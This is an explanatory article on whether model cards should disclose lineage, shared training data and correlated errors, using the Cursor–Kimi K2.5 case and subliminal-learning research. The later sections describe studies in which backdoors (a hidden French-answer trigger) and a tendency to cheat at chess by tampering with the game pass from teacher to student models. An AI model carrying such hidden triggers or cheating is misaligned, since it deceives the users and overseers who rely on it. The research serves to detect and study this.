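# Should Model Cards Disclose Lineage and Behavioral Overlap with Other Models?

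## What model cards are and what the proposal would add

A model card is a document in which a developer (the organization that trains or modifies an AI model and releases it) describes how it made the model, what the model is for, how it scored on tests and what its limits are. Most cards describe the model in isolation. Under the proposal, they would also state which earlier models it descends from, how much of its training data also went into other models, and how often it makes the same mistakes as other models. Researchers have asked for parts of this since 2024. The information matters most to people who run several models side by side and rely on one to catch what another misses.

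### How a language model is made

A language model is a program that uses a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights, to compute a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and runs the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that token's probability. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts that model's training text at more than 10 trillion tokens.

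A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so the developer trains it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to typical requests, or clinical notes if the model will work in hospitals. This is called fine-tuning, and the model whose weights it starts from is the base model. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company trains its reasoning models this way to work through a long chain of thought before they answer. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune it, and many do.

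A model can also influence another through distillation, in which a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. These outputs can be text the teacher wrote or the probabilities it gave to each possible token. Training text written by a model is called synthetic data. Distillation requires access to the teacher's outputs but not its weights.

This makes ancestry harder to see. A model without a base model can still descend from other models through its training data. OpenAI states in its summary that GPT-6 Astra "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". Further down the same form, it lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 as sources of synthetic data for Astra, along with unnamed specialized internal and third-party models.

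### From two pages to two hundred

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They were concerned that people learned of a model's failures only after it was in use. Commercial face recognition systems, for instance, were found to make far more errors on darker-skinned women. The paper proposed a one- to two-page record with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The most important part was test results broken down by group, so that a good average could not hide a bad result for one group, such as older men.

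Mitchell and colleagues considered people who combine models and included "model combination" in their list of decisions that a card could inform, but none of the nine sections is specifically for those readers. They also gave developers a lot of discretion over what to disclose. They warned that the training data information "may not be possible to provide in practice", and stated explicitly that the model details section does not require developers to reveal proprietary techniques. The two sample cards show both gaps. The card for a smile detector records that the network was pretrained for face recognition and then fine-tuned, but does not name the face recognition model. The card for a classifier of toxic comments lists the training data as proprietary and describes it briefly.

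*AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), distinguishes model cards from two related documents. A datasheet describes a dataset, a model card describes a model, and a system card describes a whole product in which several models may work together. Developers do not use these labels consistently, and some of the longest "system cards" are about a single model. NTIA was more concerned that the contents varied so much. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from a web collection called CCNet and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For Llama 2, Meta said only that it used a new mix of publicly available data. OpenAI declined to give the size, architecture or dataset construction of GPT-4, while the BigScience project published a separate card for the data behind its BLOOMZ model. NTIA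 observed that when information is missing, readers have trouble telling whether the developer withheld it or did not know it.

Model cards are now routine. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, lists more than fifty. In January 2026, 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models with published weights, had some kind of card, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

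Some of these cards already contain a little lineage. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a card as a text file that starts with a block of machine-readable fields, one of which names the base model. That field covers fine-tunes, compressed versions and merges of several models, but the documentation describes no matching field for a teacher model. Google DeepMind (2026) names Gemini 3.5 Flash, another Google model, as the base in the "Model dependencies" line of its card for Gemini Robotics ER 2. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), the company said it had added information, including on the training dataset, hoping to help developers build on the model.

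A long model card can still disclose little about lineage or overlap with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to over 200 pages and reports evaluations in seven areas, including cybersecurity and model welfare. Anthropic describes the training data and process in less than a page, mentioning "synthetic data generated by other models" without naming those models. The table of contents has no entry for errors shared with other models.

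### Three items that can come apart

A model's lineage is the set of earlier models it descends from, through their weights or outputs. Training-data overlap is the share of one model's training data that was also used to train another. Error correlation, a measure of behavior, is how much more often two models fail on the same items than independent models of the same accuracy would. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be wrong on about one question in a hundred. If two models with that accuracy are both wrong on five in a hundred, their errors are correlated.

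Two models can share an ancestor, training data, or mistakes without sharing the other two, although models with a common ancestor often share all three.

A model can descend from another without sharing its mistakes. For example, a developer could have a teacher model write ten million worked arithmetic problems, use a checking program to remove every problem with a wrong answer, and train a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model descends from the teacher, but it has seen none of the teacher's own training documents, and the filter removed the mistakes it might have copied. Even without a filter, a student can avoid many of its teacher's mistakes. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned larger models on the answers of smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The students correctly answered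 71.9% of the test questions that the small teacher got wrong but that the large model could get right when trained on the true answers.

Two models can share training data even if neither descends from the other and they tend to make different mistakes. For example, two developers might each pretrain a model from scratch on the same web crawl, after which one fine-tunes on case law and the other on clinical notes. On an exam that mixes law and medicine, the models' mistakes could well fall on different questions, so that they fail together less often than expected by chance. The shared crawl is the realistic part of this example. OpenAI names Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, as a source for GPT-6 Astra. The two largest sources on Meta's first LLaMA card, which make up 82% of the data, are filtered extracts from the same archive.

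Two models can make correlated errors without sharing an ancestor or any training documents. Suppose one developer trains a model only on Finnish text and another trains one only on Portuguese. Both models receive text as tokens several letters long, so neither has direct access to the letters. Because of this shared design, both may miscount the letters in the same long, made-up words.

Lineage and behavioral overlap are usually hard to separate in real models. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions, matching each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers to exclude similarities within model families. Even after accounting for accuracy, the more accurate models had more mistakes in common. This is good evidence that models with no declared common lineage share errors, but weaker evidence that they do so without any common lineage.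 Matching across developers would not exclude a model distilled from another company's model, and many of the 130 presumably learned from much the same web pages.

### Who has asked for what

Goel and colleagues focus on behavior, studying what happens when one model grades another or labels its training data. They want researchers to report how similar the models are and to correct for that similarity. Their practical request is to publish a model's prediction on each test question alongside its total score, so that anyone can work out which mistakes two models share. They do not ask for training data or ancestry, or say that the figures belong in a model card.

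Chae and colleagues want model cards to disclose lineage. They describe a "hidden heritage problem", in which someone who builds on a published model cannot tell whether its way of refusing requests, or its slant on moral questions, came from an earlier model in its lineage. Their proposed card template has entries for base models, distillation, synthetic data and feedback from other AI models during training. It covers models with published weights and excludes closed models that a provider runs on its own servers.

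*Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (Wang, Iranzad and colleagues, 2024) proposes machine-readable "unified model records", modelled on systems that track dependencies between software packages, so that a fault found upstream could trigger a warning to everyone downstream. The proposal grew out of a medical case. The developers of PLIP, a model that links pathology images with text, trained it partly on posts from Twitter, which later changed its rules on data use, and partly on a subset of the image collection LAION-5B. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, and some of that material may have reached PLIP. Wang and colleagues looked for other medical models that depended on PLIP and found four. The search took more than 60 hours of reading papers and technical reports, at least two hours for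 each dependent model. They had put more than 50 unified model records online, and wrote that they did not aim to compel the makers of closed models to reveal training details.

So two groups advocate disclosing lineage, and one advocates disclosing behavioral overlap. None of them asks for a figure for the training-data overlap between two models, although records that name datasets would at least show when two models used the same one. Their motives also differ. Someone who uses a single model has reason to care whether it descends from PLIP, and Wang and colleagues' argument would hold even if nobody ever combined two models.

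### The argument for disclosure

The case for adding all three items to the card, however, does depend on combination, and can be stated as five premises.

1. People combine models and rely on their failing separately. They take a majority vote, or have one model check another's work. Three independent models that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions produce a wrong majority on only 2.8% of them. If the three always err together, the figure stays at 10%.
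2. Models often fail together.
3. Lineage, training-data overlap and error correlation would show a user where to expect this, and so which models to combine.
4. Developers are well placed to supply the information, since they know what went into a model and have it in hand before anyone else does.
5. The benefits of disclosure exceed its costs, among them the work involved and the loss of trade secrets.

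The first two premises are about the world and don't depend on what a card includes. The other three must hold for each item separately. A developer might be the best source for a model's ancestry but a poor one for its error correlations, or the reverse, and an item that is easy to publish may give users little useful information. So someone could accept the argument for one item and reject it for the other two.

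The answer also depends on what "should" means. It could mean a norm, under which a developer who leaves the entry blank looks careless but faces no other consequence. It could also mean a contract term that a hospital or bank requires when it buys a model, or a law with penalties. A separate choice is whether the information goes to the public, paying customers, or a regulator bound to confidentiality. A developer who would never publish the name of a teacher model might still give it to a regulator. NTIA favored giving some information to everyone and sensitive information only to groups, including government, that can be trusted to protect it.

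The setting affected how much OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra's training data in two public documents. In the model's system card, published on September 3, 2026, OpenAI describes the data as "diverse datasets" and says nothing more about where they came from. In its summary for the EU's AI Act, dated a day earlier, OpenAI names Common Crawl and three of its own earlier models.

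## Lineage: which earlier models count as ancestors

The definition of "ancestor" determines whether the three older GPT models that supplied synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra count as its ancestors. The most workable definition counts an earlier model as an ancestor if the developer started from its weights, or if its outputs helped determine how training changed the new model's weights.

### Descent through weights

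Fine-tuning is the most familiar way to reuse weights. In continued pretraining, the developer resumes next-token training of a pretrained model on a large amount of new text, usually from a narrower field such as code. In merging, the developer combines the weights of two or more models of the same design, for example by averaging them, so the result has more than one parent. Developers also compress models to make them cheaper to run. They can quantize a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, or prune it by removing the weights that matter least.

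Reusing a model's weights leaves evidence in the new model's weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) describes a similarity score computed from the weights of two models. The score stayed between 0.999 and 1.000 when the researchers quantized Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to 8 and then 4 bits, when they pruned 10% to 30% of its weights, and when they merged two variants of a related math model. A second, finer measure dropped under 4-bit quantization and heavier pruning, so it gives some idea of how much a developer changed the model.

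The score was just as high between DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and its base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. DeepSeek made that model by fine-tuning the Qwen model on text generated by its own reasoning model, R1. The model therefore has two parents, but comparing weights can reveal only the Qwen one, because R1 contributed training text rather than weights.

### Descent through outputs

Anyone who can query a teacher model can distill on its text, but distilling on probabilities requires deeper access because the student learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to all possible next tokens. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes using this second method to make smaller versions of Apertus, a Swiss family of open models. For each token of training text, the developers stored about 2 kilobytes of probabilities from a larger Apertus model. The token itself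 takes up only a few bytes, so the student had far more to learn from at each position than it would have had with plain text. The smaller models had much the same profile as their teacher, including its weakness in math.

Developers use synthetic data for more than distillation. A developer might have a model write textbook chapters, or programming tasks with tests, without wanting the new model to answer questions the way the old one does. Microsoft's Phi-4 models rely heavily on synthetic data, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026). The model that wrote the data still influenced which subjects and errors appear in it, so that model counts as an ancestor.

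AI feedback is the least visible route. An existing model grades the new model's attempts during reinforcement learning. The new model learns only from the scores and may never be trained on text the grader wrote, but the scores still pass on the grader's preferences. For example, if the grader gives long answers higher scores, training makes long answers more likely.

A model used only for evaluation is a borderline case. Chae and colleagues propose a card template on which developers tick the ways each upstream model influenced the new one, and one of the options is "evaluation or judging only". Such models could arguably be left out of the lineage because they may contribute very little information. If a developer asks a rival's model to pick the best of eight finished versions, the choice carries at most three bits of information, the equivalent of three yes-or-no answers. A grader that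 passes or fails a million attempts during training can contribute up to a million bits. But the difference is one of degree, and a developer who adjusts the training after every round of judging is in effect using the judge as a grader.

### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

The best-known dispute over an undisclosed ancestor concerns Cursor, an AI code editor made by the San Francisco company Anysphere, which also goes by the name Cursor. Questions about the ancestry of its models began with Composer 1 in October 2025. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) pointed out in *Composer* that Cursor had not said whether it trained the model from scratch or started from one with published weights. When asked directly, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company's focus was on reinforcement learning. According to KrASIA's *Coding tools Cursor and Windsurf found using Chinese AI in latest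 releases*, both Cursor and its competitor Windsurf were relying on Chinese models.

Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026. *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) described the model as "frontier-level at coding" and credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining requires an already pretrained model, so a careful reader could have inferred that Composer 2 had a base model, but Cursor did not name it.

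VentureBeat reported that a developer posting as Fynn identified it within hours. Fynn routed the editor's traffic through a proxy server, read the outgoing requests and found a model identifier ending in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is a model with published weights from Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, and "rl" usually stands for reinforcement learning. Fynn noted that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 too. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. VentureBeat's account is more detailed, and a user who raised the matter on Cursor's forum linked to Fynn's post.

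Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the link the same day. He said about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) also reports. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog from the start" and promised to do better with the next model.

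It was briefly unclear whether Cursor had permission. *Cursor dodged the huge bullet about Kimi K2.5*, by the blogger deepakness, reports that several Moonshot employees posted that Cursor had not asked them for a license, and that those posts then disappeared. On March 20, Moonshot's official account congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under an "authorized commercial partnership". Willison (2026) reproduces the full statement.

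That settled permission but left attribution open. In the forum thread *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, the user who asked about Kimi quoted a clause from its license that requires companies to prominently display the model's name in any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot's statement does not mention the clause, and the agreement through Fireworks may have replaced it.

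Cursor has since named the base. In its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, Cursor explains that it chose Kimi K2.5 for its running costs, speed, and results on internal tests of coding knowledge and of how well each candidate predicted Cursor's own code. Rush thanked the Kimi team in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Cursor's report also mentions another outside model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Cursor gave it three different amounts of continued pretraining to check whether better prediction of code led to better results after reinforcement learning. The experiment may have influenced Cursor's decisions, but nothing from the Qwen model went into Composer 2, so it is not an ancestor.

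Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* states in one sentence that the model starts from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. It also says that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, points out that Cursor did not disclose which model generated those tasks. So Cursor had become open about descent through weights, but readers still could not trace descent through outputs.

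Cursor then stopped using an outside base and began training its next model from scratch, according to The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model*. In July it released Grok 4.5 with SpaceXAI, the AI company led by Elon Musk, which had by then acquired Cursor, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* names no base model or outside teacher, but it does say that the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor's own product, among them records of developers working with AI agents. Cursor's editor has long offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so those records probably contain a good deal of text written by rival models. This is sensitive because OpenAI and Cursor have been in a dispute over distillation, as the market research firm IDC (2026) notes.

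### Hard cases

Text on the open web poses the most basic difficulty. Any recent web crawl contains some text that chatbots wrote, and that text helps determine the weights of any model pretrained on the crawl. Taken literally, the definition would make every popular chatbot an ancestor of every new model. No developer could compile that list, and readers would learn little from it because it would be nearly the same on every card. The definition should therefore count a model's outputs only if someone who prepared the training set used the model deliberately, or chose material knowing that the model had helped write it. Ordinary web text would then belong in the description of the training data. Cursor's records of agents at work would still count, because Cursor chose them as training material and could tell which models its users were running.

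Developers may not know which models a vendor used to produce the data they buy. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 medical answers supposedly written by doctors, but the vendor generated them with a rival's chatbot. The chatbot is an ancestor because the vendor used it deliberately, even if the developer doesn't know about it. Chae and colleagues allow for this by letting developers answer "unknown" when asked about synthetic data. That answer is more useful if the developer has asked the vendor, and a purchase contract could require the vendor to name any models it used.

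Many ancestors are models that the developer never released. OpenAI used unnamed internal models to produce some of GPT-6 Astra's data, and *The Future of Facts* lists the teacher of Google's Gemma 3 models as undisclosed. Outsiders would learn little from the name of an unreleased model alone, but it becomes useful when two released models share the same hidden teacher, because users would otherwise underestimate how closely the two are related. A code name would be enough, provided the developer used the same one on both cards.

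A model can also be distilled from itself. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserted hints at points where the model had gone wrong, then trained it to produce the same probabilities without the hints as with them. This is technically distillation, but it adds no earlier model to the lineage.

Each card could name only the model's immediate parents and leave readers to trace more distant ancestors from card to card. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this can work for fine-tunes. It used the base-model field on Hugging Face cards to reconstruct family trees across three rounds of fine-tuning, but had to exclude every model without that field. If one model's card leaves the field blank, readers can't trace that model or its descendants any further back.

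Kimi K2.5 may be a distant ancestor of this kind for Grok 4.5. Cursor used AI agents to build Grok 4.5's training environments, and describes this as one way "the previous model" sped up work on the next. Earlier in the same announcement, it calls Composer 2.5 its previous model. If Composer 2.5 built some of those environments, then its own parent, Kimi K2.5, is a grandparent of Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 has no base model. Readers can trace this link only because Cursor named Kimi in the Composer 2.5 announcement.

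It is hard to say how much of a grandparent model's influence survives. Even for ordinary fine-tunes, *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) had to estimate some of the similarities between grandparents and grandchildren from pairs of sibling models.

### Where to set the threshold

A card could list every model the developer used in any way. This rule is simple to state and would have put Kimi K2.5 on Composer 2's card. It would also include Qwen3-Coder, which Cursor used only for an experiment, and any coding assistant that helped engineers write the training software. If the rule extended to web text, it would also include the chatbots whose output appears in that text. Readers would have to search a long list for the one or two models that matter.

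A minimum share of data or compute would shorten the list, but it gives the wrong result even for base models. According to Robinson, Kimi K2.5 made up about 25% of the compute behind Composer 2. According to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026), Cursor's own training made up 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, which leaves about 15% for Kimi. With a 20% threshold, Cursor would have to name Kimi for Composer 2 but not for Composer 2.5, although both models started from the same weights. Kimi's share fell only because Cursor trained for longer, using nearly six times Kimi's compute instead of three times.

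Such shares also depend on what one counts. The Decoder reported Robinson's figure as a quarter of pretraining. That differs from a quarter of total compute, which also includes reinforcement learning.

A threshold based on share of training data would work no better. Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 trillion tokens, then teaches it when to refuse requests using 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each from another company's chatbot. Those answers are 0.001% of the data, yet they could determine most of how the model refuses. By comparison, if chatbots wrote 2% of the pretraining text, that would be 200 billion tokens, or 2,000 times as much. A model that acts only as a grader contributes no text, so it would never reach the threshold. Chae and colleagues avoid part of this problem by asking separately for the upstream share of all training data and of the data used for alignment,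 meaning training in how the model should behave. They ask for these figures only where available and don't use them to decide which models to list.

The remaining option is to list only ancestors with a detectable effect on behavior. This is closest to what people who combine models want to know, but the result depends on which effect the developer tests for. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), for example, studied how small language models internally represent whether a statement is true, and found that different models arrange categories of statements in similar ways. The paper had predicted in advance that shared lineage would explain the similarity. Some of the models, including Meta's Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 2, had learned from larger teachers. But two models without a teacher, TinyLlama-1.1B and OLMo-2-1B, ranked fifth and seventh of fourteen, ahead of both Llama models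 and the smaller Gemma. The closest comparison is between TinyLlama and the smallest Llama 3.2, which have the same architecture and nearly the same size. A simple classifier that read truth from their internal states scored the same on both to three decimals.

The teacher left no measurable trace on this property, so a card based on such a test would omit the teacher even though Meta itself describes the distillation. A different test, such as one for shared mistakes, might well detect it. A developer who preferred not to name a teacher could choose a test that was unlikely to find it.

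This threshold also fails people who need lineage for reasons other than behavior. The hospital models that depended on PLIP had a possible link to illegal images, which would matter even if it had not affected their answers. Moonshot's license requires attribution based on a product's users and revenue, regardless of how much the product's behavior differs from Kimi's.

Deliberate use in training is a better test than any of these. A developer would name every model whose weights it started from and every model whose outputs or scores it or its vendors deliberately used in training, however small the share. It could also give the share, if known. Cursor would have to name Kimi K2.5 for both Composer models, along with any model that generated the synthetic tasks, but not Qwen3-Coder. Meta would have to name Llama 3.2's teacher. The rule would not cover what a model learns from chatbot text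 on the open web, and a developer that filters its data with dozens of small models would have to publish a long list. A developer could also keep its list short by never asking vendors what they used, so the rule would have to require developers to ask.

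## What a model inherits from its ancestors

Under that rule, a downstream user (a person or organization that builds a product on someone else's model) would learn the names of a model's ancestors. The names are useful only if the user can learn things from them that testing the model or reading its training data would miss or take much longer to find. For example, a user who wants to know whether a model gives bad medical advice can ask it medical questions and, if the developer published the training data, read some of it.

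### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Some traits do get past such checks. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait of its teacher from data that has no visible connection to the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. In their best-known experiment, they told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, fine-tuned on those lists, came to prefer owls too.

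Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with other animals. The procedure has five steps:

1. The researchers give the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
2. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They throw out every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
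4. They fine-tune a student on those replies. The student is a fresh copy of the same model and never sees the prompt about cats.
5. They ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

When the experiment used wolves instead of cats, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best setting for the model's default system prompt. The 10,000 training examples contained only numbers.

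More serious traits than a taste for wolves can pass the same way. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports on students that picked up violent tendencies from data that never mentioned violence. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues gave a teacher a backdoor, a behavior that appears only in response to a trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained on its number lists answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, and never on prompts with a man's name or no name. The same researchers steered another teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the model before that training.

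Naming the teacher could help here. Someone testing the first student would have little reason to compare prompts with women's and men's names, but if she knew the teacher had this backdoor, she could check for it in an afternoon. Knowing which model was the teacher helps her only if somebody has already found the backdoor in it.

At first, the effect seemed to require a common base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Dubiński and colleagues, three of whom worked on the original study, got a similar result with a skill. They fine-tuned a Qwen model to count letters, then trained students on its answers to unrelated questions. A student with the same base improved from 27.3% to 44.1% accuracy, and to 59.8% in a modified setup. A student based on Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control. Direct training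 raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was capable of learning the task.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained this with a short mathematical argument, which *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates. The teacher and student both start from weights θ₀, and a change Δ gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are θ₀ + Δ. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on number prompts differ from the starting model's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes.

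The student starts at θ₀ and takes one training step to close the gap. That step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ turns the gap in outputs back into changes in weights. Multiplying the step by Δ shows how far the student moves in the teacher's direction:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²

This square cannot be negative, and it is zero only if the teacher's trait left its number outputs unchanged. Otherwise, the student moves at least partly in the direction of Δ. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small training step, Δ is also the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so the student acquires some of the trait.

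A model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how a student can pick up a teacher's liking for owls by training only on its numbers. The model's number output is *a* + *b*, its liking for owls is *a*, and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 1, which also raises its number output to 1. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to match that number. Raising either weight helps equally, so both end at 0.5, and the student gets half the teacher's liking for owls. Now suppose the student has a different starting point, and its number output is *b* − *a*. Training lowers *a* to raise that output, so the student ends up liking owls less than it did before training.

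The proof covers a single training step, whereas real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested whether the result holds over many steps. They used a small network that reads handwritten digits, with ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs that serve no purpose. The teacher learned to read digits. The student, from the same starting weights, learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise, yet it went on to read 55% of real digits correctly, when guessing would give 10%. Training moved the student toward digit reading on 78% of the steps, though only very slightly each time. When the researchers removed that movement from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026),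 in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, found that in the same kind of network, the student gained the teacher's ability only when both had the same starting weights.

However, a student that shares its teacher's starting weights does not always pick up the teacher's behavior. In a paper mainly about simulated quantum networks, Zhang and Chen also tested ordinary ones. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained a student with the same starting weights only to match the teacher's outputs on digits. The student picked up about 41% of the teacher's confusion when both were small, simple networks, but essentially none when both were convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition.

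### How the finding has changed

Two papers from June 2026 suggested that the effect was narrower, tying it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that the effect rose and then fell as they made the add-on larger, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. The student that named wolves in 50.4% of its answers did so in only 12.9% when the researchers removed the system prompt it had trained with. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA. Many models would still be exposed, because companies that let customers fine-tune their models often use LoRA.

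Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw the effect only with LoRA, and offered an explanation for why it occurs only when teacher and student share a base model. A prompt about owls shifts the teacher's internal states in a roughly constant direction, and a student trained on the resulting numbers learns nearly the same shift. When the researchers canceled the shift while the teacher generated the numbers, the students acquired almost nothing. Different models represent owls differently, so a shift that makes certain numbers more likely in one model doesn't do so in another.

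In October, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) challenged both limits in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect while training all the weights, though in a model over forty times smaller than the Qwen model in the June papers. They also found it between models that had different starting weights, training data and architectures. They trained thousands of students from two families of small research models, Pythia and OLMo, on number lists, and varied what teacher and student had in common.

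They compared these students with controls trained on numbers from an unbiased model. A student counts as an "exceedance" if it gives the target animal a higher probability than every control. The gains below are how many percentage points higher the student's probability is than its matching control's, and the medians include only exceedances.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them | Largest gain |
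|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia: same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia: different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Pythia: different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo: same starting weights, different training data | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
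| OLMo: different starting weights, same training data | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia and OLMo: different architectures | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

The medians include only students that beat the best control. This hardly matters for the same Pythia model, where 97% of students did so and about 48% of all students gained more than the median of 35.3 points. When starting weights and data order both differed, 81% of students failed to beat the best control, and only about 10% gained more than the median of 0.8 points. A typical student in that group therefore did not stand out from the controls.

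The cross-model effect is still real, since 5,010 students in that condition beat every control and chance would rarely produce more than 586. A few gains were large. But the percentages depend on which training settings the researchers tried, and in Pythia the strongest transfer between models often followed very long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The 19% figure is therefore not the chance that a commercial model has picked up a trait from an unrelated teacher.

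The importance of shared starting weights varies by model family. In OLMo, sharing training data was associated with slightly more transfer than sharing starting weights. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, found that small differences between models matter too. Without using a teacher model, they shifted a model's favorite animal by leaving selected numbers out of its training on random lists. The numbers that worked best varied even between models made with the same recipe but a different random start or data order.

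Documentation can be wrong about whether models started from the same weights. Tang and colleagues found that some published Pythia models, supposedly trained from different starting weights, had started from the same ones, so the researchers had to train new models for the comparison.

### Text or probabilities

The results changed when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. They had the student write ordinary prose, screened out mentions of the animal, and trained the student to match the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next token. Preferences now passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. In 13 of the 30, the teacher from a different model passed on more than a teacher made from the student's own base, so a shared base no longer reliably predicted how much would pass.

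One reason is that the probabilities can contain information about the animal even when the text never mentions it. A teacher that likes bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability in places where nobody would write it. Transfer dropped sharply when the researchers removed 43 animal-name tokens from the comparison, and almost none remained from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one. Much of this transfer may therefore be ordinary learning from information that a reader of the text cannot see.

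Dubiński and colleagues also found that a teacher's probabilities pass on more than its text does. They trained a teacher model on an arbitrary numerical function that could not have been in any language model's earlier training data. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words learned part of the function, while a student trained on the words alone learned only to answer in the right format. The French backdoor did pass through plain number lists, but it took 4.5 million of them instead of 90,000, and the effect was weaker.

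Most of these experiments use small models, artificial traits and a teacher with one exaggerated peculiarity. Dubiński and colleagues say they have not established how much such transfer matters in commercial training. Real distillation data is larger and more varied, which they think could make the effect stronger.

### Finding the trait without the name

Newer methods can recover some hidden traits by inspecting the training data, which weakens the case for naming a model's ancestors. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method that searches for the system prompt that would make a given set of number lists most probable. The method identified the teacher's favorite animal in 18 of 20 attempts, while seven standard search methods never did. It even worked on some data that did not pass the trait to a student.

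But the search runs on the teacher's own base model. An investigator who doesn't know which model that was would have to try candidates one by one, so knowing the lineage makes this inspection easier. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) needed less information, identifying nearly every student's trait from that student's weights alone.

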